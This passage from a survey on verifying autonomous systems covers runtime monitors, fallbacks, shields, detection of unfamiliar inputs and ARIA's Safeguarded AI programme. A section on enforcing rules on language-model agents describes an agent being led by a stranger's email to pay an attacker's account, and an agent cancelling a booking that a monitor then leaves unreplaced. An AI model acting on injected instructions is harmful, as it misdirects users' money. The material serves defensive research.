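- A model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
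- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough.
- Every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first reply is sound, but allowing properly for uncertainty might make the guarantee too weak to use for something like a chatbot. The second is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong, while a dangerous plan needs an accurate model of only the steps it relies on. The third is a good defence against critics who prefer testing, although it doesn't make the modelling any easier.

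Dickson also sees little sign that AI will supply the missing models and measurements before the dangers arrive, though it may speed up the search for proofs. He asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that would reveal tampering, which would help if manufacturers built it and buyers could trust them.

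*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is just as sceptical about the biology and adds an economic objection. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks that verified tools proposed as a replacement for generally capable AI can't compete with it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA set aside £59 million to test Dalrymple's plan. He wanted to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, an AI system that improved on existing operations and came with a quantitative guarantee. He hoped this would persuade other countries that they could agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine UK teams would work on safety-critical applications.

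ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers, but it cancelled the award while choosing the winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

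ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that they had done so. This leaves the economic objection largely untested, because the applications were supposed to show that organisations would choose a safeguarded system over an ordinary one.

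Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme will instead use AI to produce verified systems that make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

A world model for cybersecurity can be much smaller than one for a street or a human body. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to attacks that consist of sending data to a program. The program's possible behaviour is then bounded, so engineers can in principle describe all of it. The call excludes phishing, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. ARIA says it made the change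 because of the speed of AI progress, but the change brings it closer to the kind of work that Dickson expected to succeed.

The call offers £20 million, mostly for three to six teams that will use AI to build and verify security software. In each eight-week cycle, they will spend six weeks building, and then a separate team will spend a week trying to break the result. ARIA wants these attacks because a specification may be incomplete, and a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in use.

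ARIA's accounts of the programme describe tools and models, but no gatekeeper controlling a real operation. Its featured example is a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the chains and begun testing ideas with companies. In cybersecurity, ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. According to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will name the successful teams "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals.

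## Checking the assumptions during operation, and falling back

A proof about a car has to cover every journey, but its passengers only need the environment model to be right on their current journey. A component called a *monitor* can compare the model with the car's own measurements as it drives, and if the two disagree, the car switches to a *fallback* behaviour. The monitor doesn't have to show that the model is right in general. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, doubt that anyone could, because no model of a physical system is ever quite perfect.

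### Deriving a monitor from a proof

The obvious thing to monitor is the safety requirement itself. But "no collision" becomes false only when the car has crashed. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because once the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, the proof no longer shows that braking will work. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, instead tests whether the car's latest movement fits the model, which can reveal a problem while there is still room to act. It works in four steps:

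1. Engineers prove the safety claim [α*]P, which means that P stays true however often the cycle α of deciding and driving repeats.
2. They write a second claim about two successive sets of measurements: some run of α leads from the first set to the second.
3. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover, tries to prove this claim. It can't succeed, because the measurements could be anything, but the attempt reduces the claim to conditions in ordinary arithmetic. These conditions are the monitor.
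4. On the road, the car's computer puts the measured numbers into the conditions after every cycle.

If a braking car has speed *v* and gap *g* at one measurement, and *v*⁺ and *g*⁺ after a time *t*, the conditions include

*v*⁺ = *v* − *Bt* and *g*⁺ = *g* − (*vt* − *Bt*²/2).

If the car starts in a permitted state and every cycle passes the check, the theorem applies to everything measured so far. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of the RSS driving rules, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime.

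Real measurements never satisfy such equations exactly, so engineers widen the model to allow for sensor error and small disturbances. Otherwise the car would keep falling back unnecessarily.

The test above is the *model monitor*. ModelPlex also derives a *controller monitor*, which checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the engine and replaces any that the proof doesn't permit. The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so a *prediction monitor* checks beforehand whether a command would still be safe if the car's motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

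Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that acted every two seconds. At four seconds the controller chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor drained the tank instead. Later an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 litres per second began. The controller monitor could not detect it, because the controller's commands were all permitted, but the model monitor detected it at its next check. The disturbance was small enough for draining to keep the tank safe.

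The monitor is itself a program and could contain mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model down to the executable code and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not show that the physical surroundings fit the model, so the monitors check this during operation.

### A car with weaker brakes than assumed

In the braking example, the model is based on the car braking at 5 m/s², but on ice the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It starts braking at 21 m/s with 44.1 m left. After half a second, the model predicts a speed of 18.5 m/s, or between 18.25 and 18.75 m/s if engineers allow a disturbance of 0.5 m/s². The measured speed is 20 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm.

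The alarm is correct but comes too late to prevent the crash. The car now needs 100 m to stop and has less than 34 m. Its fallback is to brake, which it is already doing.

Suppose instead that the car had touched its brakes for half a second at 20 m/s, 150 m before the obstacle. It would have slowed to 19 m/s rather than the predicted 17.5, and the alarm would have come with 140 m left. Stopping from 19 m/s on this ice takes about 90 m, so the fallback would have worked. A monitor that checked only the invariant would not have raised an alarm, because 140 m is far more than the 36 m the car calculates it needs.

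The prediction monitor could have prevented the crash without early braking, but only if engineers had set its limit wide enough. To cover this ice, they would have to allow a disturbance of 3 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s would then need a gap of about 137 m before it could accelerate, even on dry roads. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if reality may differ from the model without limit. In that case, the monitor can still detect deviations at each measurement, but the fallback can only reduce the danger as early as possible.

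The monitor detects the effect of ice on the car's speed even though the model has no variable for ice. A monitor can therefore detect some hazards that no designer thought of, as long as they change something the model predicts. It can't detect a mattress that the sensors miss until the car hits it, because the mattress doesn't affect the measurements before then.

### Simplex and shields

Engineers were already using monitors to switch between controllers in the 1990s. In the *Simplex* arrangement, a complicated, unverified controller normally runs the system, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified one before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. For the car on a straight road, the complicated controller could be a neural network and the simple one could just brake. The switch would use the test from the braking proof. Platzer explains that ModelPlex monitors do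 the same job, but come with a proof of correctness and check the physical model as well as the controller.

A *shield* removes individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before each decision, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. For the car, the list would contain accelerating and braking if it passes the braking test, and only braking if it fails. This keeps the learner inside the safe range from its first attempt.

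Both arrangements depend on the assumptions behind the switch or the list. On ice, the Simplex switch hands over control too late because it uses the same incorrect braking rate as the rest of the system.

They also need the distance to the obstacle as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer putting simple, well-understood guards around AI components to trying to prove the components reliable. But they recognise that a guard for a driverless car can seldom perceive other vehicles without AI. They suggest guarding that guard with simpler or different systems, until the last layer is conventional engineering. This reduces how much any single network must be trusted, though several layers may still miss the same obstacle, such as a mattress.

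### Learning when the model fails

A shield needs a rule for what the learner may do once the model is wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer propose *justified speculative control*. In each cycle, a model monitor checks whether the last movement fits the model. If it does, the learner must choose an action that the controller monitor permits; otherwise, it may choose any action. They prove that if the model is accurate, the learner never enters an unsafe state during or after training.

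They tested this in a simulation of a car following another. The car could brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After training, they ran what it had learned from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
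| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The result of zero confirms the theorem in a case it covers. Compared with ordinary learning, the car also followed steadily more of the time, but it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. The paper's text states that justified speculative control fell behind less often, but its table contradicts this. The verified model always allows the car to fall further back, so a controller that kept losing the car in front would satisfy the safety requirement.

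In a second experiment, the gap had a 5% chance at each step of suddenly shrinking by two units, which the model did not account for. Justified speculative control crashed from between three and seven of the starting states, depending on how long it trained, while ordinary learning crashed from more than 10,000. In a third experiment, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the learner for returning to behaviour that fitted the model. When the probability of a disturbance was 50%, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

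These results are encouraging, but each disturbance was a brief jolt, and the car then moved as the model predicted. On ice, the model would be wrong every time the car braked. The safety theorem doesn't cover the actions the learner chooses freely after an alarm, and in a later paper Fulton and Platzer call this part of the method a "best-effort attempt". A driverless car on a real road also can't learn from a crash and then try again from the same starting state.

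ModelPlex responds to the same alarm in the opposite way, by imposing a verified action. Neither response is unconditionally proven safe, because the verified action was verified in the model that has just failed. Braking is still the best available action if the brakes are weak, but it is useless as a fallback if they have failed altogether. A car that was free to try other actions might then learn to slow down by steering uphill.

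Fulton and Platzer's more cautious alternative starts with several verified models. The car may take only actions that are safe in all of them, and it discards any model that its measurements contradict. With one model for dry roads and one for this ice, a car at 20 m/s would need 120.5 m before accelerating. After braking once on a dry road, it could discard the icy model and use the shorter distance. The car can also choose actions that are certain to rule out at least one model, such as a harmless touch of the brakes. The guarantee depends on one of the models being right, just as Bengio and colleagues' guarantee depends on one of their hypotheses being right.

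Designers can add models by specifying how a model might change and how its proof changes with it. This is easy for the braking car because the proof holds for every positive braking rate, so the car could replace 5 with the 2 it has measured. If the road gets icier further on, 2 will also be too high.

### What a monitor leaves undecided

Even a perfect monitor leaves open what the system should do after an assumption fails. Leahy and colleagues give the example of weak brakes. A monitor can detect that the car no longer slows as quickly as required. The car could then brake earlier in future, stop, or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and someone has to decide which of these is acceptable and then verify it. Leahy and colleagues observe that engineers have fewer tools for specifying reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour has become impossible.

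They set out this analysis in 2024. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2026) call the problem a "grand challenge" in the title of *Open-world verification*, which the Proceedings of the IEEE accepted in revised form in January.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system that has left its operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. A car's operational design domain, for example, can restrict the weather, place, time of day, traffic and road.

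Suppose a company designs a car for roads without ice, and the car measures a braking rate of 2 m/s² instead of 5. The monitor would receive the same measurements whether the car had met ice or its brakes had worn faster than the engineers expected. If the road is icy, the car is outside its domain. The model may still be good for the roads it was meant for, and the car should leave the icy road or wait. If the road is dry and the brakes are worn, the car is inside its domain and the model is wrong. Waiting for warmer weather won't help, and every other car of the same age may have the same fault.

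Leahy and colleagues say that neither existing monitors nor statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed to make this distinction. A thermometer would help in this example, but only because there are just two possible explanations and we know both.

They would also like a system to work out how far a change has weakened its verification, and to warn its users. More ambitiously, the system might run new tests and update the verification, although engineers would then have to verify the part that does the updating. They want a formal version of the operational design domain for other settings too, such as people's homes, which vary in different ways from roads. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) report in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that an IEEE guide to the subject is nearing completion after six years, and that it covers open challenges as well as recommended practices.

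### When stopping is dangerous

The usual fallback for a vehicle is to stop. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, use it for a simulated delivery robot whose proof assumes a maximum speed for moving obstacles. In their illustration, the assumed maximum is 0.2, but an obstacle can reach 0.25. A monitor detects the false assumption and makes the robot brake. The safety requirement is passive, which means the robot only has to be stationary if a collision occurs. If the obstacle is a hospital bed on its way to an operating theatre, a stationary robot in the corridor could still do harm.

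Bloomfield and Rushby give a stopped train as an example of a safe failure. A stopped train is usually safe because signals keep the next train off the same track, but a car that stops in a freeway lane has no such protection. In fog, a driver travelling at 30 m/s might first see the stopped car from 80 m away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², she hits it at about 23 m/s (84 km/h), even though the stopped car has met its requirement for passive safety.

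Stopping is not always a good fallback. On a level crossing, a car should usually keep going until it is clear of the tracks, even if its monitor has just reported that the model is wrong. In the San Francisco power cut, waiting cars added to the congestion. An aircraft can't stop in flight. Jeannin and colleagues found billions of situations in the ACAS X table in which no advisory was inside its safe region, so a monitor that rejected the system's advice in those situations would have had no verified alternative.

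A designer can deal with some of these cases by strengthening the invariant from "the car has room to stop" to "the car can reach a place where it may safely remain". A car that maintains this condition won't enter a level crossing until there is space for it on the far side. On a freeway, it might have to keep a route to the hard shoulder open.

But the stronger invariant depends on more assumptions. The shoulder has to exist and be empty, and the car has to be able to steer there after whatever fault caused the alarm. If the cameras have failed, the car may be unable to find the shoulder, and stopping in its lane may be the least bad choice. Designers therefore need several fallbacks, and a rule for choosing between them that still works after part of the system has failed. The car can also hand control to a person, but this works only if the person is ready to take over.

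### Enforcing rules on software agents

Researchers have recently applied monitors to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to send email or move money. If every action passes through such a tool, a monitor can read exactly what the agent is about to do, whereas a car's monitor has only estimates from sensors.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the user has to confirm it. The response is a fallback, and whoever writes the rule has to choose it.

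Rules about single tool calls can miss harm that develops over several steps. For example, an agent might read a stranger's email and pay a small bill to the account named in it without ever exceeding a payment limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies monitors that check the whole sequence of calls against a formal rule about which calls may follow which. It tests them on two existing sets of security tests, AgentDojo and STAC, without running a live agent. It concludes that such monitors need a trustworthy record of where each piece of data came from. Without one, a monitor can't distinguish an account number supplied by the stranger from one supplied by the user.

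*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the strongest results. Its system, Agent-C, translates rules about the order of actions into logic and enforces them while the language model writes, so the model can't produce a forbidden call. In several sets of tests, with models of different sizes, the agents followed the rules 100% of the time and caused no harm. They also completed at least as many tasks as agents with other safeguards.

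We should expect the 100% if the enforcement works, because the system blocks anything that would break a rule. The absence of harm is more informative, but it applies only to the harms in those tests. The paper also reports that language models can write the rules from policies in ordinary language. This would save a lot of work, but it brings back the problem of weak specifications.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that the developers of each enforcement system introduced it with their own benchmark, and that most of the tests involve deliberate attacks. It measured the effect of similar checks on an agent's actions and found no significant improvement. Those checks were not Agent-C, so the result doesn't contradict Agent-C's figures, but it is a good reason to want independent tests of the system.

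Blocking a call can also do harm, just as stopping a car can. Suppose an agent changing a traveller's flight cancels the old booking, and then a monitor blocks the new one because the fare is over the limit. The traveller now has no flight, even though the agent obeyed every rule. A rule that required the agent to secure the new booking before cancelling the old one would prevent this, but someone would have to foresee the problem to write that rule.

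## Recognising an unfamiliar situation

ModelPlex's monitors detect departures from a written model. To cope with anything the model leaves out, a system needs a more general way to recognise an *unfamiliar situation*, one unlike anything in its design, training or experience. Most research on this concerns *classifiers*, programs that sort inputs such as camera images into known categories.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

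A classifier may have low confidence because several of its known categories fit. Somebody pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so a car's classifier might give each a probability of about 50%. One of the known categories may well be correct, and a closer look may show which.

An input may also differ from the training data even though it shows something familiar. For example, a medical classifier trained on one hospital's scans may receive scans from another hospital with different procedures. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The second hospital's scans are a hard case because they show the same disease, so the classifier may still be right and an alarm would then be needless.

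A third possibility is an object from a category that the classifier was not trained on. Detecting such objects is called *open category detection*. Suppose a car's designers finished training its classifier before the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, went on sale. The rider stands upright like a pedestrian but can move much faster. If the classifier must assign every object to a category it was trained on, it may label the rider a pedestrian with high confidence, and the car will then predict that the rider will move at walking pace.

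Finally, the way the world works may change while everything looks the same. After a flat tyre, the car responds differently to the steering, but its cameras show the same road. Even a perfect image classifier would not detect this, so ModelPlex's monitors suit this case better.

Classifiers often make confident mistakes about categories they were not trained on. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes experiments in which Dietterich's group gave classifiers examples from such categories. As the group added training data, one type of classifier became very confident that the new examples belonged to its known categories, but no better at detecting that they were unfamiliar. A neural network trained on small photographs made much the same mistake with pictures of characters from the computer game NetHack.

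### How detectors work

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting low-confidence answers helps somewhat, but doesn't deal with "fooling images", which mean nothing to a person but which the classifier labels confidently.

The way classifiers compute probabilities partly explains this. Suppose an image of a pedestrian gets raw scores of 10 for "pedestrian", 4 for "cyclist" and 2 for "car". The classifier raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.7%. An unfamiliar object might get 5, −1 and −3. Every score is five lower, but the differences between them are the same, so "pedestrian" again gets 99.7%. A detector can tell the two images apart by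 their highest raw score, known as the *max logit*, but not by their highest probability.

Other detectors compare the input with known examples. A distance method measures how far the input is from the nearest training example, or from the nearest few. A density method checks whether the input lies in a sparse region. The *local outlier factor*, for instance, divides the input's distance from its neighbours by the neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. An *Isolation Forest* cuts the data at random until the input is separated from everything else, which takes fewer cuts when the input is unusual.

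A detector can also use a second task that should fail on unfamiliar input. In the early 1990s, a self-driving van called NavLab used a network that predicted the steering angle and reproduced the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the predicted steering angle was unreliable. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, says very few people can get this to work with modern networks, because a network can learn to compress images in general, and then it reproduces unfamiliar ones well too.

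Comparing images pixel by pixel is of little use, since moving the camera slightly changes most of the pixels. Detectors therefore usually work on the network's learned representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that the network computes from the image. But the network learns only features that help to separate the known categories. If it never had to tell a wheel from a shoe in training, it may give a Onewheel rider and a pedestrian almost the same list of numbers. This is why Dietterich doubts that anyone can guarantee detection.

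### Dietterich's progress report

Dietterich ran into the problem while counting insects in streams, which scientists do to measure pollution. Entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and his team used them to train a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up leaves and rubbish. In 2011, the *equal error rate* for detecting new species was 20% by a simple estimate. This means that a detector set to make both kinds of error at the same rate would miss a fifth of the new species and reject a fifth of the known ones. He concluded that the classifier wasn't usable until somebody solved this problem.

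In his 2016 presidential address to the AAAI, Dietterich proposed anomaly detection as one of the remedies for unknown unknowns. His 2024 talk included an experiment in which a student in his group trained a network on 80 categories of photograph and tested it with 20 others. Each detector was scored by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen new image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The max logit scored 0.72 and the highest probability 0.67. The Isolation Forest scored 0.51 and the local outlier factor 0.44, little or no better than guessing.

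Distance and density methods failed because the new images weren't outliers. Dietterich and Guyer found that training pulls the known categories outwards from the centre of the representation, while most images from new categories stay near the centre and others land among the known ones. Their explanation, the *familiarity hypothesis*, is that a network "doesn't detect novelty, it detects the absence of familiarity". A network trained without elephants gives an elephant a low score because the animal's head fails to activate the features it has learned, not because it detects the trunk and tusks.

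They tested this by blurring the object in each photograph and recording which features weakened. Features that respond to the object and count in favour of a category made up most of the max logit, as the hypothesis predicts.

If the hypothesis is right, such detectors will make predictable mistakes. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings, which the network would accept as an ordinary elephant because extra features don't reduce the score. A half-hidden familiar object would cause a false alarm because some of its usual features are missing. On a street, the detector could rate a pedestrian behind a parked van as more unusual than a pedestrian with a long pole sticking into the traffic.

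Across several experiments, max logit detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.91. Even at 0.91, a detector scores a familiar image as more novel than a new one in about one pair out of eleven. These experiments date from 2020 to 2022, so they don't measure detectors built on the latest models. Dietterich expects large models trained on as much data as possible to help a great deal. A Onewheel would still be new to such a model, but the model would probably have the features to represent it and so distinguish it from everything else. He warns that what these models learn may be unreliable.

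### A guarantee about missed objects

To set a detector's threshold, engineers would like to know how many new objects it will miss, but they have no labelled examples of things they have never seen. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Dietterich, presents a method that works without them. It needs a clean set of familiar examples, an unlabelled set that contains some new objects, called aliens, and an upper limit on the aliens' share of that set.

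Suppose the second set has 1,000 images, of which 10% are aliens, and the engineers are considering a threshold that 90% of the clean images fall below. About 810 of the 900 familiar images in the second set should then fall below it too. If 820 images actually do, the other ten must be aliens. The detector would miss ten aliens out of 100 and raise false alarms on 90 familiar images. In general, if *F*₀ is the fraction of clean images below the threshold, *F*ₘ the fraction of the mixed set, and α the share of aliens, then the fraction of aliens missed is

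(*F*ₘ − (1 − α)*F*₀)/α.

The engineers choose the highest threshold at which this fraction is acceptable.

If they think the share of aliens is only 8%, they will expect 828 familiar images below the threshold, find 820 images there, and wrongly conclude that the detector misses no aliens. If they think it is 20%, they will expect 720, attribute the remaining 100 to aliens, and conclude that the detector misses half of the aliens. They will then lower the threshold, which catches more aliens but raises more false alarms. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the share of aliens, because guessing too high is safe despite the extra false alarms.

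Real samples vary by chance, so Liu and colleagues calculated how many examples are needed for a reliable result. If aliens make up a tenth of the mixed set and the threshold aims to detect 95% of them, the formula requires about 315,000 examples in each set to be 95% sure of detecting at least 90%. If aliens make up only a hundredth, it requires about 35 million. The formula is very cautious. In one simulation where aliens made up a tenth of the mixed set and each set had 10,000 examples, a threshold that aimed to detect 98% of aliens detected 97.5% on average.

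The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, as long as aliens don't tend to get lower anomaly scores than familiar objects. A bad detector raises more false alarms. If a detector gives aliens and familiar objects the same range of scores, it has to flag 95% of familiar objects to catch 95% of aliens. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and Liu and colleagues found higher rates on images. If a car examined one object a second, even a 3.6% rate would mean a false alarm about every 28 seconds. Overestimating the share of aliens by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by as much as 34 percentage points.

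The method also assumes that future aliens come from the same mixture as those in the unlabelled set. That is reasonable for a survey of streams, but it doesn't cover a new kind of scooter invented next year. Liu and colleagues also say such a guarantee makes no sense against an attacker who chooses the aliens. Catching 95% of aliens overall doesn't mean catching 95% of each type, either. If fallen power lines make up 2% of the aliens, the detector could miss every one of them and still meet its target.

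A detector can raise an alarm when there is no danger. The interview *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018) contrasts a car's software with a driver who sees a newspaper drifting across the road and carries on. In it, Dietterich described plans for a system that would use a learned model to predict where its actions lead. If it predicted a state that the detector rates as alien, it would take a safe action and ask a person for help. This would give the person more time, but only when the model can predict the unfamiliar state.

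### When detection can't be learned

The method above relies on a sample that contains new objects, but engineers often have only familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this case in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest error rate that its type of classifier can reach. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if all possible combinations are allowed.

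Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar situations is one reason an algorithm trained only on familiar examples can fail to find the best classifier. For example, a fallen power line may produce the same image as a clear road. The classifier makes the fewest errors by accepting that image if fallen lines are rare, and by raising an alarm if they are common. Familiar examples contain no information about how common fallen lines are, so the algorithm can't determine which response is better.

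Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited capacity, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved it with no restriction on the classifier. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't determine whether a gap contains familiar or new things.

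Both groups also found cases in which detection is learnable:

- The new inputs are all more than some known distance τ from the familiar ones. The algorithm can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never misses a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps.
- Familiar and new inputs don't overlap, and the familiar or the new ones are spread smoothly enough, with no abrupt changes in density.
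- The familiar data can come from only a finite number of sources, and for each source a single classifier is close to the best possible both on the familiar data and on every kind of new data that might accompany it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that for a finite number of sources this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.
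- The classifier is an ordinary fully connected neural network, there is no overlap, and the number of possible inputs is finite.

The last case formally includes digital images, but this helps little in practice. One way to succeed would be to memorise every familiar image, and there are far too many for that.

The condition about distance is the most useful in practice. Fang and colleagues say detection is learnable for images whose content and style are both clearly different from the training data, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard tests because the test data have similarly convenient properties. A guarantee for learners that ask for help when they are far from past experience also depends on distance. But engineers can't measure the distance to an object that nobody has invented yet, so on a street they have to assume it. The theorems show that a guarantee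 needs some assumption about what the new things are like, much as a proof about a car needs an environment model. They don't show that detectors work badly.

### Testing on surprises that designers haven't seen

Researchers who test their own detectors usually know what the surprises will be. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to prevent this in SAIL-ON, a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. According to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, six teams invented surprises, kept them secret, and tested systems that ten other teams had built. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and recognising images. The programme sorted the surprises into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

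| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
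| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A detector for strange images might catch the extra columns, but a board where players lose a piece whenever they capture one looks normal until somebody makes a capture.

In each trial, a system played ordinary games until the testers introduced a change without warning. The testers measured how often the system reported a change only after it had happened, how many games that took, and how often it gave false alarms. They also measured how well it coped by comparing its results after the change with those of a good conventional system, which did not try to adapt, before the change. If the conventional system won 80% of games before the change and the new system won 60% afterwards, the new system scored 0.75 (60/80).

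Holder and colleagues report lessons rather than scores. The most surprising is that coping with a change didn't depend directly on detecting it. Some systems kept performing well because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. Working out what kind of change had occurred didn't help much either. This suggests that designers should put some effort into behaviour that is safe whether or not the system notices a change, such as Seshia and colleagues' rule about keeping clear of every object.

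I would be cautious about generalising from this, because a system that loses a few games while it adapts can still score well, whereas a car's first mistake may destroy it. The programme also found no way to measure in advance how hard a surprise would be. In a related test based on Angry Birds, people handled changes to the physics better than the AI systems did.

### Mapping blind spots with human feedback

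When a system's representation can't separate two situations, a person who can see the difference may still be able to help. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) describes two studies by researchers at MIT and Microsoft, including Horvitz. In their example, a driverless car has no sensor that can distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. After driving alongside many white cars without trouble, it encounters an ambulance with its siren on and doesn't pull over, so the person supervising it takes the wheel.

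The car now has conflicting feedback about situations that look the same to it. If nine of the ten labels are "acceptable", a majority vote will classify all of these situations as safe. Because acceptable actions are far more common than unacceptable ones, voting would eventually classify almost everything as safe.

The researchers instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates the patterns of labels to expect in safe situations and in blind spots. Suppose people correct the car 10% of the time in a blind spot and 0.1% of the time, by mistake, in a safe situation. Exactly one correction in ten encounters is then about 39 times as likely in a blind spot as in a safe situation. The algorithm estimates the probability that each situation is a blind spot, and the car can ask a person what to do when that probability is high.

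The method flags every large white vehicle because the car still can't tell which ones are ambulances. The car may therefore ask for help many times for each real ambulance, until engineers add a better sensor. Somebody also has to be watching when the first mistake happens, or just before. The researchers tested the method only in video games, with a simulated person making the corrections.

### Near misses

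A car on the road without a supervisor gets no such corrections, but it might learn from its near misses. Some are easy to detect because the car breaks a safety margin around a known hazard. Dietterich is more interested in near misses where the car keeps to the margin. Suppose the car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, the car measures a gap of two metres and records no problem.

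The car could recognise this near miss only by working out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't jumped. That takes a good model of how pedestrians normally move, which the car may have lacked when it drove at her. Dietterich says that, at present, only people detect such disturbances and correct for them. Even after someone spots a near miss, fixing the system can be difficult. A new category of object may need only more photographs and retraining, but a new hazard may require a variable the system has never had and a sensor to measure it.

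## When to act, gather information or ask

A system that detects something unfamiliar must decide whether to carry on, look more closely, ask a person or do nothing, and any of these choices can be a mistake. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, asking is worthwhile if the likely improvement to the decision outweighs the disadvantages of asking.

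### What an answer is worth

Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a wet floor. Crossing gains 10 if all is normal and loses 1,000 if there is a hazard, such as a live cable, which has probability *p*. Asking a person costs 1. If there is a hazard, the person stops the robot at no further loss. The expected utilities are

crossing: 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*

asking: 10(1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*

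Asking is better when *p* is above 0.001, or above about 0.0011 if the person catches only nine hazards in ten.

| Probability of a hazard | Cross | Ask | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 8.99 | 8.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −1 | 0 |

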